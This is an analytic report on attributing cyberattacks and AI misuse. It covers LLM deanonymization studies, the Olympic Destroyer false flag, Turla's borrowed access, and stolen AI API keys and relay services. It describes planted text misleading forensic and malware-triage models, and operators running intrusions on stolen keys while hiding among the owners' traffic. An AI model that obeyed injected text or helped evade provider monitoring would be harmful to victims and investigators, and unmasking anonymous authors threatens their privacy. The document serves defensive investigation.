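Language models have also become good at identifying authors. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to a model that could search the web. The model named 226 users correctly (67 percent) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for the rest, so 90 percent of the names it gave were right. These users had never tried to hide, which made them easier to find than most anonymous users. In a harder test, the model identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, though the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

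In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, had even less to work with: a single text, no web access and no list of candidates. It named the reviewer for 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, and the username behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments. Paraphrasing a text with AI gave only partial protection, because clues in the content remained. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) found that a model with style measurements could attribute news articles accurately, and that rewriting guided by the model's own reasoning made the authors harder to identify.

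A provider would probably do worse, since it seldom has a complete list of suspects. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this effect. In a hypothetical case, a model picks the right person 50 percent of the time and a wrong one 2 percent of the time when the true owner is on the list. When the owner is absent, it still picks someone 3 percent of the time.

| Share of accounts whose owner is on the list | Share of the model's answers that are right |
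|---|---|
| All | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% |

Lermen and colleagues estimate that, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a more cautious version of their model could get 90 percent of its answers right, but it would find only about 9 percent of the people who could be found.

Lermen and colleagues' model relied mostly on what people wrote about, such as jobs and interests, rather than on style. Lying about one's employer takes less effort than imitating someone's prose at length, so such a model may be easier to mislead than a style classifier, though they did not test this.

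The closest tests of planted evidence come from other kinds of investigation. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), text planted in seized material misled language models assisting forensic examiners, in one case even though the model had identified the planted note. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026), where a model examined suspicious files, planted text shifted 70.5 percent of its verdicts on malware towards "benign", but only 11 percent of its answers to narrower factual questions. Neither test required the model to name a culprit. If attribution works the same way, a provider would be safer asking a model for specific facts that staff can check than asking it who is responsible.

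### Recognising a user from prompts

A provider may try to recognise a returning user by their prompts when an intermediary hides the account. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested this using prompts without network addresses or other identifying data. Several existing tools that rewrite text to disguise who wrote it had a negligible effect on how often the prompts' writers could be re-identified.

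Style alone is still a weak clue. *PromptPrint* (2026) found that comparing prompting styles ranked the right user first only 24.9 percent of the time. People differ from one another on average, but each person's style also changes with the task. For example, people write shorter, more commanding sentences when asking for code than when asking a factual question. Similarity scores for prompts by the same user were about 0.95 standard deviations higher than scores for prompts by different users. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a true match outscores a false one about three times in four. Style is therefore useful alongside payment records or network addresses, but it is not enough on its own to justify blaming someone.

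Prompts sent through an API pose a further problem because a person may have typed only a small part of the text. The rest can come from an application's fixed instructions, a template shared on a forum, or another model. The consequences for attribution are inferred from the studies of prose and code and have not been tested. If two operators used the same coding assistant, and it wrote 95 percent of each prompt, a style comparison would mostly compare the assistant with itself and could produce a false merge. If one operator then changed assistants, the comparison could produce a false split. Models have recognisable styles. In Gupta and Ishihara's experiment, a classifier told the six models and the human reviewers apart with about 87 percent accuracy. A provider could limit the comparison to the words that users typed, but there may be too few of them, and an intermediary may not mark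 which ones they are.

Rewriting may also reveal more than it hides. An operator who wants to remove traces of Russian from a post, as happened in a case covered later, may ask a model to do it, which gives the model's provider both the original and the cleaned version.

Framing a particular user by imitating their prompts should be harder than hiding, because prompts are usually private. This is again an inference. Participants in the study by Brennan and colleagues could read McCarthy's novel, and Quiring and colleagues took their samples from a public programming contest. An outsider seldom has a target's prompts to imitate, but a relay service that stores its customers' traffic may have thousands.

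## Olympic Destroyer: a forged link to North Korea

The hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics imitated another group to mislead investigators, whereas the volunteers in the authorship experiments imitated other people because researchers had asked them to. The hackers' malware carried a technical record identical to one used by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, found the record in no other malware or legitimate software it knew. A month after the attack, its analysts showed that the hackers had copied the record. In 2020 US prosecutors charged Russian intelligence officers with the attack.

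### The attack and its first suspects

On the evening of 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disabled thousands of computers belonging to the organisers and an IT supplier. Wi-Fi failed, the Olympic website went down, and some visitors could not print their tickets. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, the organisers restored their systems within several hours. The malware stole passwords from each computer it infected, used them to spread, and then ran a wiper, a component that destroyed files. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, named it Olympic Destroyer.

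Within days, researchers had found clues pointing to three countries. Talos reviewed them later that month and found a reason to doubt most of them:

| Suspect | Clue | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lazarus (North Korea) | The malware looks for a file called evtchk.txt; Lazarus had used one called evtchk.bat in a bank robbery | The older name was public |
| Lazarus | The wiper overwrites only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, as a Lazarus tool did | Researchers had published the routine |
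| APT3 (China) | 18.5 percent of the code matches a password-stealing tool | The tool derives from Mimikatz, which anyone can download |
| APT10 (China) | A function for making encryption keys had appeared only in this group's malware | Talos named none |
| The makers of NotPetya (Russia) | Both programs spread through the same Windows tools | The tools are legitimate and widely available |

Britain attributed NotPetya, a destructive program, to Russian military intelligence, the GRU, in the same month. The security firm Intezer reported the Chinese links. On 14 February Recorded Future, another security firm, reported small overlaps with Lazarus code but blamed nobody. Its analysts warned in *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) that anyone who accepts small enough similarities can build a convincing case against any of the three countries, and suggested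 that the mixture of similarities might itself be a false flag.

Later in February, anonymous US officials told the Washington Post that the GRU was responsible. They also claimed that the hackers had used North Korean network addresses as a disguise, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia 'hacked the Olympics'* (2018). The public could not check this. Schneier pointed out in *Russians Hacked the Olympics* (2018) that the evidence was classified, and he doubted the suggested motive of revenge for Russia's doping ban.

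### A record of how the program was built

A compiler translates each of a program's source files into machine code, and a linker joins the results into a single program. Microsoft's linker also adds an undocumented block of data, called the Rich header after the word that marks its end. Each entry in the header records a tool, its version and the number of items it produced. For example, a program made from three C++ files has an entry for the C++ compiler with a count of three.

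In *Rich Headers*, Poslušný and Kálnai (2020) found the header in 73 percent of about a million malicious Windows programs. They regard identical headers as the strongest link this kind of record can provide, because larger projects rarely use the same tools in the same quantities. The year before the Olympics, *Finding the Needle* (Webster, Kolosnjaji and von Pentz) had proposed using the header to tell malware authors apart, so an attacker who followed the research could have known its value.

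On 13 February, Kaspersky's analysts found that the wiper's header was identical to that of a file from Bluenoroff, a branch of Lazarus, and matched nothing else in the company's collection. But Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* explains that Lazarus protected its hidden components with passwords of 30 or more characters that were not stored in the malware, whereas Olympic Destroyer contained its own password, "123". A North Korean attack also seemed odd because Kim Jong-un's sister was attending the ceremony. These discrepancies did not rule out Lazarus, since groups can change their habits and governments can do odd things, but they persuaded the analysts to check whether the header was genuine.

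Kaspersky's *The devil's in the Rich header* describes how the company checked the header against the wiper's code. The header was typical of a program built with Visual Studio 6, a set of Microsoft programming tools from 1998, and the Bluenoroff file had been built with those tools. The wiper, however, referred to a Windows component that did not exist when they came out, and it began with startup code that only the 2010 version produces. The standard linker could not have combined that code with that header. Kaspersky also found that the 2010 tools give almost identical code a completely different header.

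Rascagnères and Mercer (2018), of Talos, also concluded in *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer* that the malware's author had copied the header from the Bluenoroff file, so the finding does not depend on Kaspersky alone. They took the header to describe the 2003 tools, while Kaspersky explained its few 2003 entries as imported libraries. The disagreement doesn't affect the result, because both firms concluded that the code itself was built with the 2010 tools.

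Verifying the Rich header's checksum would probably not have revealed the forgery. The checksum is a number at the end of the header, calculated from the header and the block of data before it. Poslušný and Kálnai found wrong checksums in 9 percent of malicious files and about 1 percent of clean ones, so a wrong checksum can reveal tampering. But in the wiper, the preceding block was also identical to Bluenoroff's. The attackers had apparently copied the checksum along with all the data it covers, so it would still have been correct. To expose the copy, the analysts had to compare it with a part of the program that the attackers had not copied.

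Kaspersky also found a version of the wiper without the forgery. Someone in France had uploaded it to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. Its header matched its code, and it no longer waited 60 minutes before shutting the computer down. According to its timestamp, the file was created at 10:42 GMT, after the attack on the resort hotels had begun. Kaspersky's explanation is that the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to add the false header. Timestamps are easy to fake, but this one matches the later US indictment, in which prosecutors allege that the wiper was launched at the IT supplier at about 7:42 p.m. Korean time (10:42 GMT). The match would be only weak evidence that the timestamp is genuine if prosecutors got the launch time from the file.

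The mismatch proves that the header was copied, but not why. Poslušný and Kálnai mention that it might have been an "Easter egg", a hidden joke to test researchers' attention, and that some malware tools have copied headers from an ordinary Windows program. To call the header a false flag, investigators needed evidence of the attackers' intent.

### The charges against Russian officers

That evidence appeared in the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020), which charges six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, the group researchers call Sandworm. Prosecutors allege that two of them, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, wrote parts of both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya. In the months before the attack, members of the conspiracy allegedly studied Lazarus malware to imitate it. This supports the false-flag reading, though the passage does not mention the Rich header.

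Other allegations connect the malware to people and servers. One officer allegedly created email accounts for a phishing campaign against an Olympic timekeeping partner, using infrastructure that also served the malware attack. Soon after the attack, the conspirators logged in to a server in Moscow to look for news of its effects. Prosecutors do not explain how they learned this. A malware file could hardly reveal what the conspirators had studied months earlier or what news they read afterward, so the investigators probably had records from servers, online accounts or intelligence agencies. In the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020), officials thank South Korea, Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter for their help. The investigators had a much wider "aperture", Rid and Buchanan's term for the range of sources open to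 an investigation, than any security firm.

Britain supported the charges on the same day. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) puts the probability that Unit 74455 was responsible at 95 percent or more and says the unit posed as both North Korean and Chinese hackers. The British assessment may rely partly on American intelligence, so it isn't necessarily independent. Moscow has repeatedly denied the allegations, as Daily Sabah (2020) reported, and the law presumes the officers innocent unless a court convicts them.

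### How the possibility of forgery weakens a match

Evidence that seems nearly conclusive loses most of its value if a rival could have planted it. Suppose that a file by Lazarus would certainly have this header, and that an unrelated file would have it by coincidence once in 100,000 cases. The likelihood ratio is then 100,000. Now suppose that, when someone else is the attacker, there is a 1 percent chance that they forge a link to Lazarus. The match is now about a thousand times more likely to come from a forger than from coincidence, and the ratio falls to about 100. In general:

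likelihood ratio = p / (f + (1 − f) × r)

Here p is the probability of a match if the suspect did it, r is the probability of a coincidental match, and f is the probability that a different culprit forged a match to this suspect. With p at 1 and r at 1 in 100,000, the results are:

| Chance that another culprit forged the match (f) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 9,100 |
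| 1 in 1,000 | about 990 |
| 1 in 100 | about 100 |
| 1 in 10 | about 10 |

The ratio can never exceed 1/f, so a more distinctive fingerprint adds almost nothing once forgery is a more likely explanation than coincidence. Even if coincidental matches occurred only once in a billion cases, the ratio in the fourth row would still be 100.

The possibility of forgery weakens strong clues more than weak ones. A 1 percent chance of forgery lowers the ratio for the prompt template in the first section's example from 80 to about 40, while the header's ratio falls by a factor of a thousand. An analyst who ignores forgery will therefore make the largest errors with the evidence that looks strongest.

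Several matches to the same suspect may also provide little more evidence than one. Olympic Destroyer resembled Lazarus malware in a file name, a wiping routine and a header. An attacker who decided to imitate Lazarus may copy all three, and multiplying their ratios would then count that decision three times.

f is hard to estimate because nobody can count the forgeries that succeeded. It also depends on the suspect and the attacker. If 5 percent of capable attackers plant false evidence and a fifth of those frame Lazarus, f is 1 percent. Most ordinary criminals would have no reason to frame Lazarus, but a government attacking the Olympics has a strong one.

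### Checking a clue against something harder to fake

Kaspersky's method works for other kinds of evidence too. An investigator checks a feature that is easy to copy against one that is much harder to fake. If the first is genuine, the two must match. The attackers could paste in a header in moments, but they would have had to build the wiper with the old tools to make the rest of it match.

Some more invented numbers show how much such a comparison can change. Suppose the chance of forgery is still 1 percent and half of all forgers leave a mismatch. Lazarus might also plant a mismatch in its own malware to look framed, a possibility Kaspersky considered, but suppose it would do so in only 1 of 1,000 attacks. A matching header on mismatched code then has a probability of 0.001 if Lazarus did it and 0.005 if someone else did. The likelihood ratio is 0.2, so the header and mismatch together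 are evidence against Lazarus's guilt. If the initial probability that Lazarus did it was 10 percent, the match alone would raise it to about 92 percent, but the match and mismatch together would lower it to about 2 percent.

How much a clue gains by passing the test depends on how hard the second feature is to fake. Passing raises the clue's ratio from 100 to about 9,000 if 99 percent of forgers get that feature wrong, but only to about 200 if half of them do. Old programming tools are not especially hard to obtain, so passing may add little.

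Investigators of Olympic Destroyer also compared the attackers' claimed identities with other records. Kaspersky traced a control server in Argentina to a reseller in Bulgaria. The buyer, "Simon", had connected from a Norwegian address belonging to a virtual private network. A related web domain was registered to "Elvis", with a Swedish address and phone number. His email address was also the contact for a small network in Kazakhstan, beyond which the investigators could trace nothing further. The records suggested that the identities were false but did not show who was behind them. The intruders worked mostly outside Korean office hours, but this did not identify them either, since they may have lived in another time zone or wanted to avoid notice.

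An AI provider could make similar comparisons with its own records. Most of the comparisons below are inferred from intrusion cases and are not documented practices of AI companies.

| Easy to claim or copy | Should agree with | Innocent reasons for a mismatch | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location given at sign-up | Working hours over several weeks | Night shifts, scheduled jobs, staff abroad | Documented for intrusions; inferred for APIs |
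| Country of the payment card | Months of network history | Travel, a private network, a parent company that pays | Inferred |
| API key | The customer's registered network addresses | A new office or server | OpenAI requires registered addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |
| A known operator's prompt template | That operator's usual tasks and mistakes | Many people share the template | Inferred |

Even in the documented API case, OpenAI's stated purpose is to control access, not to find out who misused a model.

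Working hours are a weaker check for an API than for an intrusion, because software can send requests around the clock while a person typing commands has to sleep. They are most informative for requests that someone evidently wrote by hand. An intermediary's payment card and addresses can also match each other without revealing anything about the operator.

### Dismissing true evidence as planted

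Once investigators have seen one convincing forgery, they may start to suspect genuine clues too. Olympic Destroyer contained unused code associated with EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that NotPetya had used. Talos thought the author had probably left the code as a trap, but said it might be a remnant of an abandoned feature. If the US charges are correct, two of NotPetya's developers also worked on Olympic Destroyer, which makes the second explanation more plausible. The code was still weak evidence of a link to NotPetya, because it was publicly available.

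Kaspersky was also suspicious of the evidence against Russia. The attackers' choice of hosting and private-network services resembled that of Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group that many researchers link to the Russian government. Kaspersky asked whether someone was trying to frame Sofacy, and said that press reports based on anonymous officials were spreading rumours. Kaspersky was right that readers could not verify those reports. But if the prosecutors are right, the officials had named the correct agency, and the resemblance to Sofacy pointed to the right country but the wrong group.

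The formula shows why a clue should not be discarded merely because it could be forged. If a clue appears in 60 percent of a group's attacks and, by coincidence, in 1 percent of other attacks, the ratio is 60. If other culprits also forge it 5 percent of the time, the ratio is still about 10. The ratio would fall to 1, making the clue worthless, only if other culprits forged it nearly 60 percent of the time. To count a clue in a suspect's favour, an investigator needs a specific sign of forgery, such as the mismatch between the wiper's header and its code. Kaspersky had no comparable sign that anyone had planted the Russian clues.

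General distrust of attribution also helps the guilty. In Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*, Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk said attribution was "getting impossible". Talos warned that a government could deny an attack by citing researchers who had wrongly blamed someone else. A customer who has misused a model can likewise claim that a thief used its API key. A provider should take the claim seriously, but theft often leaves traces, such as requests from an unfamiliar network or a sudden change in the account's work. If the provider finds no such traces, the claim is less likely to be true, though a thief working inside the customer's own network might not leave any either.

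## Turla and stolen API keys: acting through someone else's access

Analysts could tell that the header in Olympic Destroyer was false because it did not match the code around it. That method would not have worked on Turla, a Russian espionage group that reached some of its victims through the real servers and malware of an Iranian group. The clues pointing to Iran were genuine, but anyone who blamed the Iranians for everything on those networks would have been wrong. AI providers face the same problem when someone steals an API key, because the key belongs to a real customer who did not send the thief's requests.

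### Turla's use of an Iranian group's tools

The US government attributes Turla, which security firms also call Waterbug or Secret Blizzard, to a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). In 2017 and 2018 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that Turla was using two spying tools, Neuron and Nautilus. The NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019), produced with the US National Security Agency, reported that both tools were very likely Iranian. Turla had broken into the Iranians' systems and taken their code, passwords, lists of victims and recordings of their keystrokes, almost certainly without the Iranians' knowledge.

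Turla had several ways of using what it had taken, and each left a different mix of evidence. In the table below, a control server is a machine that intruders use to send commands to infected computers.

| What Turla did | Malware on the victim's network | Servers in contact with it |
|---|---|---|
| Installed the Iranian tools itself | Iranian, sometimes beside Turla's own | Turla's |
| Took over a backdoor that the Iranians had installed | Iranian, then Turla's | The Iranians' at first, Turla's later |
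| Sent commands through an Iranian control server | Iranian, then Turla's | The Iranians' |

Analysts would have blamed Iran if they had relied on malware alone when Turla installed Neuron, or on servers alone when Turla delivered its own tools from an Iranian machine.

Symantec's *Waterbug* (2019) describes an attack through an Iranian control server. The Iranian group, usually known as OilRig, was inside a Middle Eastern organisation's network by November 2017. On 11 January 2018 a Turla tool appeared on one of the computers. The next day that computer downloaded a password-stealing program from a known OilRig server. Two other computers received Turla tools on the same day without the use of OilRig's servers, and one of them showed no trace of OilRig.

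Symantec attributed the download to Turla, although the server suggested it was another step in the Iranian intrusion. The attribution was based on the downloaded program, a heavily modified version of the public tool Mimikatz. Symantec had seen this version in only one other attack, in 2017, when a known Turla tool had installed it. The program also had an unusual packer (software that conceals a program's contents) that Symantec had found only in Turla's malware.

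Symantec had concluded that only Turla used the packer because it also appeared on a program that installs Neuron, which Symantec took to be Turla's own tool. Four months later, the NCSC reported that Neuron was very likely Iranian, which weakened that argument. Turla could still have written the installer, and the British and American agencies agreed with Symantec that Turla was using OilRig's servers, so that conclusion stands. But analysts who mistake a borrowed tool for a group's own may then misattribute other software that resembles it.

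The agencies could compare many victims. On some networks, an address associated with Iranian hackers had installed a piece of malware, and one of Turla's servers had later connected to it. That connection required the right cryptographic keys, so Turla must have had them. The Iranians probably did not hand them over willingly. On one victim's network, investigators recovered a log showing that Turla had scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for Iranian backdoors, which would have been unnecessary if the Iranians had been willing to say where they were.

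### The same method on Pakistani servers

Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) estimates that Turla used the tools or servers of at least six other groups over seven years. The latest was Storm-0156, a Pakistan-based group that spies on Afghan and Indian institutions. Lumen, a network company that worked with Microsoft on the case, found that Turla had got into 33 of Storm-0156's control servers.

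Traffic between servers revealed the second party. Lumen was watching 11 Storm-0156 control servers and noticed that all of them communicated with the same three machines, rented from a hosting company that Storm-0156 had not been known to use. A new hosting company is weak evidence of a second group, since any group can change hosts, but Microsoft identified the three machines as Turla's. The victims could not have seen this traffic because it ran between the attackers' own servers.

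On 4 May 2023, a computer in Pakistan was connected to a Storm-0156 control server and one of Turla's servers at the same time for almost two hours. Lumen concluded that Turla had infected the Pakistani operator's computer, because the same Turla server was also receiving signals from infected machines in Afghan government networks. On their own, the simultaneous connections might suggest that the operator was running both servers.

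Turla then used Storm-0156's backdoors to install its own malware on Afghan government computers. A technician who found one of those backdoors could have correctly blamed Storm-0156 for the break-in and still missed that Turla was using it too. In a second article, Microsoft reported that Turla reached military devices in Ukraine through Amadey, malware that criminals mostly use to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines, so a victim might well have dismissed it as a nuisance. Microsoft could not determine whether Turla had paid the criminals for access or taken it without their knowledge.

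Microsoft believes that Turla uses other groups' access exclusively to help it spy, while Lumen emphasises that the practice also shifts the blame. Both can be right if shifting the blame is a useful side effect. Microsoft noticed that some of Turla's files had names similar to Storm-0156's and ran through the same legitimate Windows program. It says this may indicate an attempt to pass as the Pakistani group, which would be a false flag in addition to the borrowed access. But familiar file names may also just help malware go unnoticed.

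Borrowed access limits the value of a clue in the same way forgery does. The likelihood ratio again cannot exceed 1/f, but f is the chance that another culprit was using the suspect's real tools or servers. Testing whether the clue is authentic does not help, because the tools and servers really are the suspect's. The investigator has to find out whether anyone else had access to the same server or backdoor, which usually requires evidence from outside the victim's network.

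### Storm-2139: from stolen keys to names

In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images with the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), an investigation then revealed that the customers' keys had been stolen. Several of these customers were American companies. When Microsoft first noticed the misuse, it did not yet know about the theft, and the keys identified only the customers.

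The complaint describes a program that sent users' requests to a proxy server, which forwarded them to Microsoft with stolen keys. The key on each request therefore identified a customer who had no part in it, and the network connection led to the proxy. Microsoft calls the network behind the program Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often for payment; and users.

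In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft knew them only by the websites and tools they used, as CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* explains. The court let the company seize a website the network depended on. In January, after the court unsealed the filings, the network's members began discussing the case on channels Microsoft was monitoring.

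Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reproduces some of these messages. In one, an anonymous user joked that a developer known as "Fiz" had leaked a first name on two code-sharing websites. Another linked to a LinkedIn profile with that name. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, who it believes live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

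The messages alone would be a poor basis for naming anyone. The anonymous people who wrote them may have been guessing, and the LinkedIn profile had no posts or followers. Microsoft probably had better evidence. It says in its complaint that it identified Fiz through "investigation and discovery" (discovery is the legal process for obtaining evidence in a lawsuit) and that Fiz controlled a particular website, code repositories and stolen keys. It does not describe the records that connect the alias to the name. The complaint is also only one side's account, so it can't serve as ground truth.

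Suspected members of the network also wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One email told them to look for someone named "drago", who was using and selling Azure access. Less than seven weeks later, Microsoft named the person it believes to be Drago as a defendant. Another writer said, in a message quoted by CyberScoop, that "the old guys you are trying to sue don't even sell anything". People inside a network may know who does what, but they also have reasons to lie. Tips like these are most useful when they include details an investigator can check, and one of them listed websites and software.

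Fiz's leaked name came from code-sharing sites and a forum, and none of the published clues to it came from the content of API requests. Microsoft could tell from its logs that many customers' keys were being used to produce the same kind of image. Similarly, a researcher traced the Chinese officer through his photo album. Once Microsoft went to court, it had more than its own records to work with, but most providers will not go to court over an ordinary case of misuse.

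Identifying the network did not show who made which images. The complaint accuses four users, known only by their aliases, of generating harmful content. Three others, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, gained unlawful access but apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules. If Microsoft had treated all the requests sent with a stolen key as one operator's work, it would have blamed these three for other people's images.

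### Attacks that ran on victims' keys

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes operators who used stolen keys to carry out further intrusions. One of them, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029, was a single French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist ran the month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist's software mixed requests made with the stolen keys into the legitimate owners' traffic.

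GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. When they found a victim's AI keys during an intrusion, they switched to using them for their own work. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. One affiliate used stolen access to continue building an online shop for stolen payment cards.

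GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal operator, had previously targeted hotel-booking and financial platforms. It broke into an AI vendor's automated evaluation system and stole API keys to several providers' models. Its attacks then switched automatically from its own keys to the stolen ones, and it kept attacking the vendor while also attacking other targets. In a later campaign, it attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.

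Anthropic says that stolen credentials give an operator something to sell, computing power at someone else's expense, and cover, because the activity "is attributed to the credential's legitimate owner". This is true of the provider's logs and bills, which record whose key a request carried. An investigator may conclude otherwise, as Anthropic did in these cases when it attributed the attacks to the thieves. Readers cannot tell from its published cases how often this cover works, because if a thief fooled the company, the theft would look like misuse by a customer.

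Someone who steals an API key doesn't have to imitate anyone, unlike the forgers in the authorship experiments. Every request carries a real customer's credential, so an investigator who trusts the key will blame that customer.

### Cover is not the same as framing

None of the thefts that Microsoft and Anthropic describe shows an attempt to incriminate a key's owner. The thieves had other reasons to use the keys, and some of their behaviour would make little sense if they wanted to frame the owner. GTG-50029's software blended its requests with the owners' traffic, which makes misuse harder to notice, but someone trying to frame the owner needs the provider to notice it. The ShinyHunters affiliate who used stolen access to work on a personal card shop left evidence about themselves rather than the key's owner.

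Symantec used similar reasoning about Turla. *Waterbug* gives four possible explanations for the download from the Iranian server: a false flag, a way into the network, an Iranian origin for the program, or an opportunistic attempt to cause confusion. It argues against a planned false flag because Turla also used its own servers and recognisable tools on the same network. This is good evidence against a careful plan, but attackers can plan a false flag and carry it out carelessly. The Winter Olympics attackers apparently forgot to add the false header to one version of their wiper.

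Impersonation can also have an ordinary commercial purpose. The affiliate's card shop used a web address that imitated the French national police. Anthropic thinks the address was branding for a criminal shop rather than bait for victims, and nobody would seriously suspect the police of running the shop.

The clearest attempts to direct blame in these cases were the emails to Microsoft's lawyers, in which suspected members of the network accused other suspected members, not the customers whose keys had been stolen. A thief who wanted to frame a customer might similarly send the provider an anonymous tip about the account. Prompts that mention the owner's staff or projects for no practical reason would also suggest framing. Neither sign would be conclusive, since an honest colleague may send a tip and a thief may need the owner's details to attack the owner.

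### Separating a thief from the owner

A provider that finds misuse on a customer's account can look for signs that someone else has the key. The comparisons in this table are inferred from the cases above, not from a test of how well they work.

| Sign of theft | Why it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden change in tasks, language or hours | Thieves usually bring their own work | The owner has a new product or new staff, or the account has little history |
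| Requests from an unfamiliar network | Thieves usually connect from their own machines or a proxy | The owner uses changing cloud servers, or the thief works inside the owner's network |
| Requests missing from the owner's own logs | The owner's software did not send them | The owner keeps no logs, or has altered them |
| The same unusual activity on unrelated customers' keys | Unrelated companies rarely share an operator | The activity comes from a widely available tool |
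| Attacks on the key's owner | Companies rarely attack themselves | The owner is testing its own security |

A provider can detect a change in a customer's behaviour only if it knows what was normal. Microsoft says in its complaint that the Azure OpenAI Service keeps prompts for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and that some approved customers can opt out. If a thief had been using a key for longer than that, the stored prompts would all date from after the theft. Billing records may go back further, but they show only how much a customer used the service, not what the customer used it for.

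Activity that spreads across customers may be the strongest sign, because no single customer's own use can explain it. Storm-2139's users sent similar requests through the same software with several companies' keys. GTG-50020 moved the same attack from its own keys to a victim's, so a provider that had seen the earlier requests could recognise it. But the similarity has to be distinctive. Anthropic reports that GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 both used publicly available attack frameworks such as PentAGI, but treats them as unconnected. A provider that grouped accounts by framework alone would wrongly merge the two.

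The owner's records, if complete, can show whether someone else used the key. Suppose the provider's log shows 5,000 requests on a key in one day and the owner's software recorded sending 4,700. Someone else probably sent the other 300, and matching the two logs by time and content would identify them. But large companies may have many programs using one key, and some may keep no record. An owner who is responsible for the misuse can also withhold part of their own log.

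A break-in on the owner's network supports a claim that its keys were stolen, but the claim can be true without one. In at least one ShinyHunters intrusion, the thieves took a company's AI keys from its software vendors, so a thorough search of the company's own systems could have found nothing.

Some owners may also pretend that a thief was responsible. In an invented example, thieves cause 40 percent of the misuse on company accounts and the companies' own staff cause the rest, so the prior odds of theft are 2 to 3. The misuse comes from an unfamiliar network in 90 percent of thefts and 10 percent of staff cases. Seeing an unfamiliar network therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the odds of theft to 6 to 1 and the probability to about 86 percent. If staff learn to connect from elsewhere before misusing the model, so that 60 percent of their cases show an unfamiliar network,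 the ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability to 50 percent.

The provider should therefore look for evidence that the owner could not easily have arranged. A matching pattern on the keys of unrelated customers is harder to arrange than a new network address, and so is a record held by another company, such as the software vendor from which the thieves took the keys. Whether to suspend the key while checking is a separate decision.

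### When both use the key at once

Most of these comparisons rely on a key having one user at a time, so that the thief's activity replaces the owner's or stands out against it. GTG-50029 mixed its traffic with the owners', so a single account had two operators, just as Turla and the Iranian group sometimes shared one piece of malware. In such cases, neither the thief nor the owner is solely responsible for the account, because each made some of the requests.

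Suppose an owner sends 10,000 requests a day and a thief adds 200. Total use rises by 2 percent, which is probably too little to notice. Suppose also that the provider has a classifier that flags requests unlike the owner's usual work. It flags 90 percent of the thief's requests, but also 5 percent of the owner's.

| | Requests per day | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | 10,000 | 500 |
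| Thief | 200 | 180 |
| Total | 10,200 | 680 |

The thief sent only 180 of the 680 flagged requests, or 26 percent, so a provider that blamed the thief for all of them would be wrong about most. But the daily count of flagged requests has risen from about 500 to 680, and chance alone would seldom move it by more than about 45. The provider could therefore be fairly sure that something had changed on the account without knowing which requests the thief had sent. Real traffic varies more than chance alone would predict, so the provider could miss the rise if the theft were smaller or the owner had a busy week.

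The provider could tell the thief's requests from the owner's by network address if the thief connected from elsewhere, or by checking the owner's log if it was complete. Both methods fail if the thief sends requests through the owner's application or server, because those requests come from the owner's network and appear in its log. The provider would then need the owner to work out which of its users or programs started each request, and some owners do not keep that information.

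## Relay services and the distillation campaigns traced to Chinese laboratories

The hacktivist GTG-50029 mixed its requests with those of an account's owner. A relay service mixes requests from different customers on every account it controls. It pools accounts, issues its own keys to customers, and forwards their requests through whichever account it chooses. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and many developers there use relays, which they call "transfer stations". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* describes an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found relays charging as little as a tenth of the official price.

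In 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese AI laboratories of using relays for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distil their own models, but the leading American providers prohibit customers from using outputs to train competing models. Anthropic had to identify individual customers behind the relays in order to name the laboratories.

### Many customers on one account, one customer on thousands

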